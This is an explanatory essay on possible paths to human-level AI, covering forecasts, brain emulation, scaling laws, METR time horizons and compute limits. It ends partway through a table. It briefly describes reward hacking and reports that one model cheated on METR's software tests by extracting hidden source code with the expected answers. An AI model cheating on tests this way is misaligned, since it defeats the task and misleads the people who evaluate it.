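# Research paths to human-level AI, and what safety research can do before the path is known

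## Human-level AI and what it means to know a path to it

Human-level AI, which most of the field calls artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a hypothetical AI system that performs most cognitive work at least as well as people do. Several of the largest AI companies are openly trying to build it. A research path to human-level AI is a proposed sequence of research and engineering steps meant to produce such a system, and researchers disagree about whether any current proposal counts as one. This disagreement matters for safety because people trying to make the system safe have to choose what to work on before they know its design.

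### How present systems are made

Today's leading systems have at their core a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters, of which a large model has many billions. Engineers break text into tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Software then compares the prediction with the token that did follow and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69; a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Over N tokens the average penalty, or loss, is

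L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

An algorithm called gradient descent nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network picks up whatever regularities lower L, including those of grammar, geography and arithmetic, without anyone programming them in. Developers train networks on images, sound and video in much the same way.

After this stage, a network continues text. To get it to answer questions and complete tasks, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that earn reward become more likely. Some of the reward comes from human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its score becomes the reward. Some comes from automatic checks. For example, the model attempts a programming task many times, writing out its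 intermediate steps, and software rewards the attempts whose code passes the tests. Developers also give the model tools, such as a browser, and reward whole sequences of actions. Below, "present methods" means training by prediction followed by reinforcement learning.

In both stages a score stands in for what the developers want, but it can be a poor measure of it. A model rewarded when tests pass may learn to tamper with the tests instead of repairing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Alignment research tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Safety research includes alignment, along with tests for dangerous abilities, ways to monitor and restrain a system whose aims are uncertain, and protection against theft and misuse. Much of this work depends on the system's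 design; for example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is useless if the system doesn't write its reasoning down.

### Three definitions of the target

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The study acknowledges that this definition leaves open which tasks count and how much is "most".

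The best-known expert survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), used a much more demanding definition. It polled 2,778 researchers in October 2023 about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The definition includes manual tasks such as wiring a house, which was one of the questionnaire's milestones.

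In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a test for human-level AI that is stricter than RAND's on quality and excludes manual work. The panel consists of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests).

| | Sarma and colleagues (RAND) | Grace and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
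|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Most economically valuable work | Every task, manual ones included | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard of comparison | Human level | Human workers | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Cost | No limit | Below human cost | At most five times human cost |
| On sale? | Not required | Not required | Required |
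| Median year | None of their own | 2047 (asked in 2023) | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it comes before 2100 (asked in 2026) |

Suppose a company builds a model that does nearly all desk work very well but can't do physical work. It meets RAND's definition on a generous reading of "most", and it could pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test once it is sold at an acceptable price. It is not high-level machine intelligence, because that also requires solving robotics. Two people who agree on every fact about the model can therefore disagree about whether the company had a path to human-level AI. The definitions also differ on price. A system that matches human professionals but costs ten times their wages meets only RAND's definition, and its developers would have to make it cheaper to meet the others.

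A definition can also help identify which abilities AI still lacks. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others to score AI on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released that year, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst deficits. A path to human-level AI on that definition has to include a solution for memory, but a path on an economic definition does not need one if developers can work around the deficit and still get the job done.

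A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will exist, usually given as a range of probabilities. Grace and colleagues pooled survey answers and got a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Such figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the same survey asked other respondents when machines could do every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, the 50% date was 2116. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away among respondents who named a year for a given probability, and 34 years away among those who named a probability for a given year. Forecasts also depend on their conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date of 2050 applies only if they do. A forecaster who held both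 medians would put the overall 50% date some years after 2050.

Forecasters also need to specify which event they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the day a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and from measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

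### Four degrees of knowing a path

Once people have fixed the target, they can still mean very different things by knowing how to reach it.

The least they can have is an existence proof. The human brain is one for general intelligence: about a kilogram and a half of tissue, running on some 20 watts, does the work, so no law of physics forbids it. An existence proof contains no instructions. (Nor does a definition of an ideal agent such as AIXI, a mathematical construction that no computer could run in full.)

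A component list is more useful. It divides the goal into parts, specifies what each part must do, and marks the parts that nobody can yet build. The danger is that it may omit a necessary part, since an incomplete list looks just like a complete one.

A forecastable recipe is a procedure that researchers can already carry out, with a measured relation between its inputs and its results. The standard example in AI is scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a language model's error from its size and the amount of training data. How useful such a recipe is depends on whether it forecasts the result people want.

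Last comes a working system, after which the only remaining quarrel is over whether it meets the definition.

Forecasting a date is a separate skill from all of these. People can and do give dates with no path in mind, using past rates of progress or hunches. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis, based on rather few data, in which forecasters tended to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they made the forecast. Many forecasts of dates in the 2040s are thus weak evidence that anyone knows a path. Conversely, an engineer may know every component needed and have no idea how long the hardest one will take.

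Having a recipe that works also doesn't require understanding why it works. Engineers built useful steam engines decades before physicists had a theory of heat. Similarly, the training procedure for a language model fits on a few pages, and its developers can follow it exactly while only partly understanding what the finished network computes. This gives safety researchers a real system to experiment on, but little basis for a guarantee about the next one.

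### The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists at the time split nuclei by firing protons at them, but nearly all the protons missed, and the beam consumed far more energy than the few hits released. Radium, which gives off heat for centuries, was already an existence proof of a sort, but Rutherford was right that nobody had a practical method.

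The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and, by his own account, saw a way round it soon afterwards while crossing a London street. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carries no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough lump would sustain the process by itself. If k is the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the generation before, N₀ neutrons become N₀kᵍ after g generations. This number shrinks towards zero if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

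When Szilard filed for a patent in 1934, he knew all the components he needed except the decisive one, the element. He tried candidates for years without success, and in December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, suggesting that it give it up. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, and by the spring of 1939 groups in Paris and New York had shown that each split released enough new neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible.

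Physicists then quickly developed a method whose results they could predict. Enrico Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues stacked uranium inside graphite, which slows neutrons down, in piles too small to sustain a reaction. They could calculate k for a very large pile from how the neutrons thinned out across a small one. An early pile in 1941 gave a k of about 0.87. Purer graphite and uranium raised k above 1 during 1942, and the team could then work out how big a reactor had to be to sustain a chain reaction. On 2 December 1942 Chicago Pile-1 did so, with k a few hundredths of a percent above 1.

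The eminent expert's dismissal was right about the methods he knew, but it was no guide to the one that eventually worked. Szilard made little progress for five years. Then two chemists who were not looking for a chain reaction found what he was missing, and the remaining work took just under four years. People remember this story because it ended in success, so it is a poor basis for generalising. The sun has always shown that fusion is possible, and researchers have had serious lists of the components needed for controlled fusion since the 1950s, but no fusion plant yet supplies commercial power.

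Fermi also had an advantage over AI researchers, because he knew in advance which value of k he needed, and why. Researchers can forecast a language model's prediction error, but they have no agreed theory of how low it must be for the model to do most human work.

### Whole brain emulation

One proposed route to human-level AI is to copy the human brain, which already shows that human-level intelligence is possible. This approach, called whole brain emulation, means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop in Oxford, lists the components this would require, grouped into three stages.

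In the scanning stage, technicians preserve a brain, cut it up and image every piece. Most workshop participants thought this would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. In the translation stage, software traces each neuron through the images, finds the synapses where neurons meet and identifies cell types. It then estimates how each part behaves and assembles the results into a mathematical model. A computer runs the model, connected to a simulated body in a simulated environment. Sandberg and Bostrom's milestones start with a worm, followed by an insect or snail (trained before scanning, so that experimenters can check whether the emulation remembers the training), a mouse, a larger mammal and a human being.

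The builders of a brain emulation would not need a theory of intelligence. They would need the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another, and thought would have to emerge from these. The plan assumes scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, a simplified description can replace the brain's finer workings without changing what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom stated that emulation fails if no such level exists.

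Seventeen years later, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Mapping has advanced the most. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map, published in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Researchers have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, of adult fruit fly brains, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, present one that covers a male fly's whole central nervous system. In mice and humans, researchers have densely mapped only small pieces of the brain. The largest mouse piece is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified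 cells.

Recording a living brain is harder. No team has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time; the best figures are about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Such recordings matter because a wiring map leaves out most of what a model needs. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes how Philip Shiu and colleagues built the leading fly model, published in 2024. The map supplied the connections and the number of synapses between each pair of cells. The modellers used machine learning to infer from the images which chemical each synapse uses. They gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread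 to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it should. Tests in live flies, using light to activate the relevant neurons, confirmed some of the model's predictions but not others.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems joined this model to a simulated fly body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company next aimed to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. Days later, the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". The Transmitter reported that Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington responded by training a network built on the worm's wiring to drive a virtual fly body. If a network with a worm's wiring can be trained to move a fly's legs,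 a walking virtual fly is poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. Carboncopies, an organisation devoted to brain emulation, also disputed the uploading claim and asked the field to agree on criteria for success.

In 2026, then, some parts of the path to emulation are better known than others. There is an existence proof and a good list of components. The time and cost of mapping can now be roughly forecast. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press), whose writer also worked on the 2025 report, estimates that a full mouse map would take about five years and $100 million, whereas a 2023 estimate was 17 years and billions of dollars for human proofreading alone. Inferring what a neuron does from how it looks is still an open problem, and the path as a whole is only as well known as that step. The same writer expects a human emulation within a few decades, as does the Allen Institute,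 but the two estimates are hardly independent because one of the institute's scientists also worked on the 2025 report.

### From speculation to a dispute over sufficiency

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought the path to emulation was clearer than the path to artificial intelligence, because emulation had a well-defined goal and artificial intelligence had no clear measure of the distance to success. Few AI researchers in the early 2010s would have disagreed. DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, made general intelligence their stated aim when hardly anyone claimed to know how to reach it. Neural networks were winning contests in image recognition and Go, but only one task at a time. In the 2016 edition of the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. In the 2022 edition, that date had moved by only one year.

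The argument changed once there was a recipe, which was to scale up language models. OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for these models in 2020, and the larger models that followed could write, translate and program without separate training for each. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the survey date fell from 2060 to 2047 in one year. The median forecast on the website Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to roughly 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. The Metaculus forecast is for a peculiar target, though. 80,000 Hours points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that its definition includes robotics, where progress lags, and omits long projects and original scientific insight.

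By late 2026 the dispute is mostly about whether present methods are enough. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that human-level AI has gone in a decade from "far-fetched speculation" to a concrete target, and that its likely architecture is "more concrete than ever (but not certain)". That caution is notable because nearly all of them work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies pursuing that target. They also allow that present methods may run into limits by the end of the decade. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubt that scaling up these methods will produce human-level AI. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that some leaders of the top laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. A few months later, the median forecast among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was still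 2050. Different definitions explain part of that gap but not all of it, since Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, reached very different conclusions.

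## Scaling up present methods

The argument that present methods will reach human-level AI if developers scale them up has four premises:

1. A model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add parameters and training data.
2. Lower error, combined with more reinforcement learning, brings broader ability.
3. Computing power and the other inputs will keep growing for long enough.
4. Present methods lack nothing essential.

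Sceptics such as Sutskever and LeCun mostly dispute the claim that nothing essential is missing from present methods. Researchers have many measurements of error, ability and inputs, but this claim needs its own kind of evidence.

### Forecasting the error

The best-known scaling law comes from Google DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their final losses:

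L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the preceding words don't fully determine the next one. The other two terms are the extra loss from a network of limited size and from a limited amount of training. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

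The team's own test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model the size term is 406.4/(7×10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.08, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4×10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.16. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with ten times the compute can multiply both N and D by the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. This lowers the loss to 1.86. Another tenfold increase in compute lowers it to 1.81, a smaller improvement than the first.

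DeepMind tested the forecast by training Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The result also overturned the advice from a 2020 OpenAI scaling law, which had implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers who followed that advice built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

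The 2022 fit had errors of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the formula did not fit them. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 was enough to inflate the data term by about 13%. The fitting software had also stopped too early, as one of the original team's lead authors confirmed. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. Working the same example with both sets gives these losses, with the extra compute split evenly between parameters and data:

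| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute | Floor (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original constants | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
| Corrected constants | 1.97 | 1.92 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

The original and corrected fits predict similar losses for a model like Chinchilla, but at a hundred times the compute, the original predicts a loss just below the lowest that the corrected fit allows at any scale. The practical advice has held up better than the constants. The corrected fit implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice is robust to changes in the underlying data. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that ratio minimises only the loss for a given training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a small model for much longer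 because it is cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula describes the original experiments well when fitted to all of them, but predicts held-out models less accurately as the gap in compute between them and the fitted models widens. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one full set of training runs, the two formulas made similar errors in their most distant predictions, but on a reduced version of the set, the error from Hoffmann's formula was about six times as large. The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to models trained on another collection of web pages and got a floor of about 1.87. The evidence therefore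 supports the premise that error falls predictably over the next step or two in scale. Across many orders of magnitude, it is fairly safe to predict that error will fall, but not exactly how far.

### Why a forecast of error is not a forecast of ability

A model with a loss of 1.94 gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% on average (geometric mean). A larger model with a loss of 1.86 gives it about 15.5%. We cannot predict from that difference which programs the larger model could write or which proofs it could follow.

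By Hoffmann's formula, Chinchilla's loss is less than 0.06 below Gopher's. Despite this small difference, when researchers tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, they found that Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher, which they could not have learned without running the exam.

The disconnect has several causes. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them have little to do with whether an answer is right. Long tasks also turn small improvements into large ones. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 13% of such tasks. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Smooth improvement in each step can therefore look like an ability appearing suddenly. The formula also covers only the prediction stage of training, whereas reinforcement learning can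 change what a model does without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

Loss is still a useful sign of progress. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published the history of its models' perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) in November 2026 and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development. But researchers have to test models on tasks to find out what a model with a given loss can do.

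### Task time horizons

Ordinary tests are poorly suited to tracking progress over many years. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release: the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem by using the time people take to do a task as a common unit.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest contains 66 small steps in software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest contains research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. METR records or estimates how long skilled people need for each task, has a model attempt it, and fits a logistic curve to the success rates. The curve can be written as

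p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks in human time. The model itself may finish in minutes.

The first four values below come from the January edition of METR's estimates (2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

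| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

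In METR's January edition, the time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

The larger problem is that the set has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, relying on estimates for the rest. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements in that range are unreliable. A model that solves nearly every task in the set could therefore have a time horizon of 20 hours or 200.

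Cheating makes the estimates less reliable. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours or at more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted such attempts, and endorsed neither figure. Because of this behavior, known as reward hacking, a rising score can partly reflect a growing skill at cheating on the test.

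In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

A horizon at 50% reliability is also a generous measure, since few employers would keep someone who failed half the time. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, k would equal 1, and the same curve would put the 90% horizon at under two hours and the 99% horizon at about ten minutes. METR's data can't reliably show performance at such high success rates, but the calculation shows how much the reported horizon depends on the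 reliability required.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, takes a different approach. It puts the results of many existing benchmarks on one scale, using a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. In this method each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty q and a steepness s. The expected score is

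1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − q))).

Software searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. An old model and a new one may have no test in common, but they can still be compared through models that have scores on both the easy and the hard tests. The zero and the size of a point are conventions, so a model that scores 165 isn't 10% more capable than one that scores 150.

Scores on Epoch's index rise from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The increase averaged about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about 16 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

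Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on the index corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 16 points a year, the horizon would double every four months or slightly less, close to the trend METR found by timing tasks. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from the same models METR had measured.

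### Tasks that software can check

Both measures rely mainly on tasks whose answers software can check. Much of reinforcement learning uses such tasks too, so models may be improving fastest at the kind of work that people use to measure them.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists the ways METR says its tasks differ from real jobs. All the tasks can be scored automatically, which limits how open-ended they can be. None involves coordinating or competing with other agents, few require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and few penalise mistakes heavily. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small and unrepresentative group. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

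METR tested some of this directly in its November update. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their judgement is improving too, though from a lower starting point. Recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

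Data from inside AI companies show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on real research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Hong's group at Epoch tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

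Naam calculates that models reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's trend are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the code might work up to ten times faster. A tenfold adjustment would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold, which would close in seven months if the length of tasks models can do reliably doubled every four months.

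That reply works only if performance on real tasks is improving as fast as performance on benchmarks, and Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October. OpenAI's figures show substantial progress on real tasks, but a few months of data from one company are not enough to tell whether that progress is keeping pace with benchmarks. There is strong evidence that scaling brings broader ability in work that software can check. The evidence for other work is weaker, and models are further from matching a competent employee than the headline horizons suggest.

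### Effective compute

The argument also depends on continued growth in the inputs. Forecasters combine these into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, effective compute triples on the same hardware.

Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth factors. Computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, investment in hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about three. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. At that rate, each year the industry would take a step like the one from a loss of 1.94 to 1.86, though each step would reduce the loss by less than the one before.

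Some of the three factors are better established than others. The hardware trend has lasted six decades. The investment figure covers only the past decade, when a small industry became a very large one. Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest to measure, because the result depends on which task and level of performance researchers choose. The threefold figure originated in work on image recognition. Studies of language models found similar or higher rates over a shorter period, and a 2025 estimate across many benchmarks was about sixfold.

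These uncertainties compound. Tenfold annual growth gives a thousandfold increase in three years, which Genewein and colleagues think possible by the end of the decade. The increase would be about 11,000-fold if algorithms improved sixfold a year, or about 90-fold if they improved threefold a year but investment stopped growing.

### Limits on the inputs

Money is the most obvious limit. If a company or industry spends $100 billion on hardware this year and multiplies its spending by 2.5 every year, it will be spending nearly $10 trillion a year five years from now, about a third of the annual output of the United States. Investment therefore can't keep growing at the recent rate for long, whatever happens to AI.

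Electricity sets a similar limit. If the energy efficiency of chips improved by 1.5 times a year, in step with their price, a developer who followed the investment trend would need 2.5 times as much power every year. A developer that started with one gigawatt would need 39 after four years, more than Great Britain uses on average. New power stations and chip factories take years to build, so shortages would probably slow growth before they stopped it.

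Genewein and colleagues reply that continued growth to 2030 is credible because companies are already investing in energy production and gigawatt-scale computing sites. They add that even if investment levelled off, improvements in hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a given AI system by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This argument is weaker for the most advanced systems. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, so a budget freeze might also slow algorithmic progress, and the next generation of models may need far more computation per task.

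A time horizon also leaves out what the work costs. METR has tried to measure this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI model get the same improvement for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The six models tested had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300, and above its horizon, each model achieved less than people would for the same money. Falling prices would help the models, but people had already improved the program 33-fold, and the models' ideas often weren't very original.

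Text is limited too. By Hoffmann's rule, data must grow as the square root of compute, so a model with ten thousand times Chinchilla's compute would need 140 trillion tokens. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate by acting in simulations and the real world. This has worked well for mathematics and programming, where a checker can discard bad attempts. It may work less well where nobody can write a reliable checker, so the shortage of data and the reliance on checkable tasks could be the same problem.

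### Whether progress will slow

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, gives one reason. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and the post attributes the difference to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning from a tiny base. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a developer's training compute, raising its share to 50% multiplies it by fifty without increasing total compute. After that, reallocation can at most double it, and further growth requires more total compute. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, although it still gave a median of three years to AGI.

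By late 2026 the slowdown had not appeared on the main benchmarks. Epoch's index was still rising at about 16 points a year in September, and METR still found exponential growth on checkable tasks in November. AI systems that help with AI research might also delay the slowdown by speeding up work on algorithms, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests they may already be doing so. None of this refutes a forecast about 2027. Developers can gain from the shift towards reinforcement learning only once, and both the optimists and Ord would have expected a few fast years after 2024.

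## Whether present methods lack something essential

Even if computing power kept growing for years, scaling would fail if present methods could not produce some ability that human-level AI needs. Most critics of scaling make a version of this argument, which has three premises:

1. Human-level AI needs a particular ability.
2. Present methods can't produce that ability at any scale.
3. Additions such as tools, a memory store or a search through many candidate answers won't supply it either.

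All three have to hold. Without the third, for instance, developers could leave the gap in the model and build around it.

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun as saying, before he left Meta, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Sutskever calls the years from 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field is now back in an "age of research", with bigger computers. Three other critics are Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning; Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI; and the psychologist Gary Marcus. Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever explained their views to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late 2025.

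| Critic | Ability he thinks is missing | Premise he mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Predicting and planning in the physical world | 2: predicting text can't teach it |
| Sutskever | Generalising from few examples as well as people do | 2: more of the same training won't close the gap |
| Sutton | Learning from the results of one's own actions | 1 and 2: intelligence requires it, and imitating people's text doesn't provide it |
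| Marcus | Reliable reasoning about unfamiliar cases | 2: he thinks explicit symbolic rules could supply it |
| Karpathy | Continual learning, among others | 2, for now: he expects about a decade of work to fix it |

Premise 3 is the least defended. Marcus wants to add programs that follow explicit rules to neural networks, and Karpathy considers the remaining problems hard but solvable. Of the four, only LeCun and Sutton think a language model is the wrong foundation.

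LeCun has also offered a mathematical reason for premise 2. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1% and n at 10,000, that is about 0.005%, so long answers should almost always fail. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. But models that write out their reasoning do correct mistakes, and some now produce very long proofs that pass a mechanical check.

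### A profile of abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and others, shows roughly where present AI systems fall short. It scores them against a well-educated adult, with up to ten points for each of ten abilities.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
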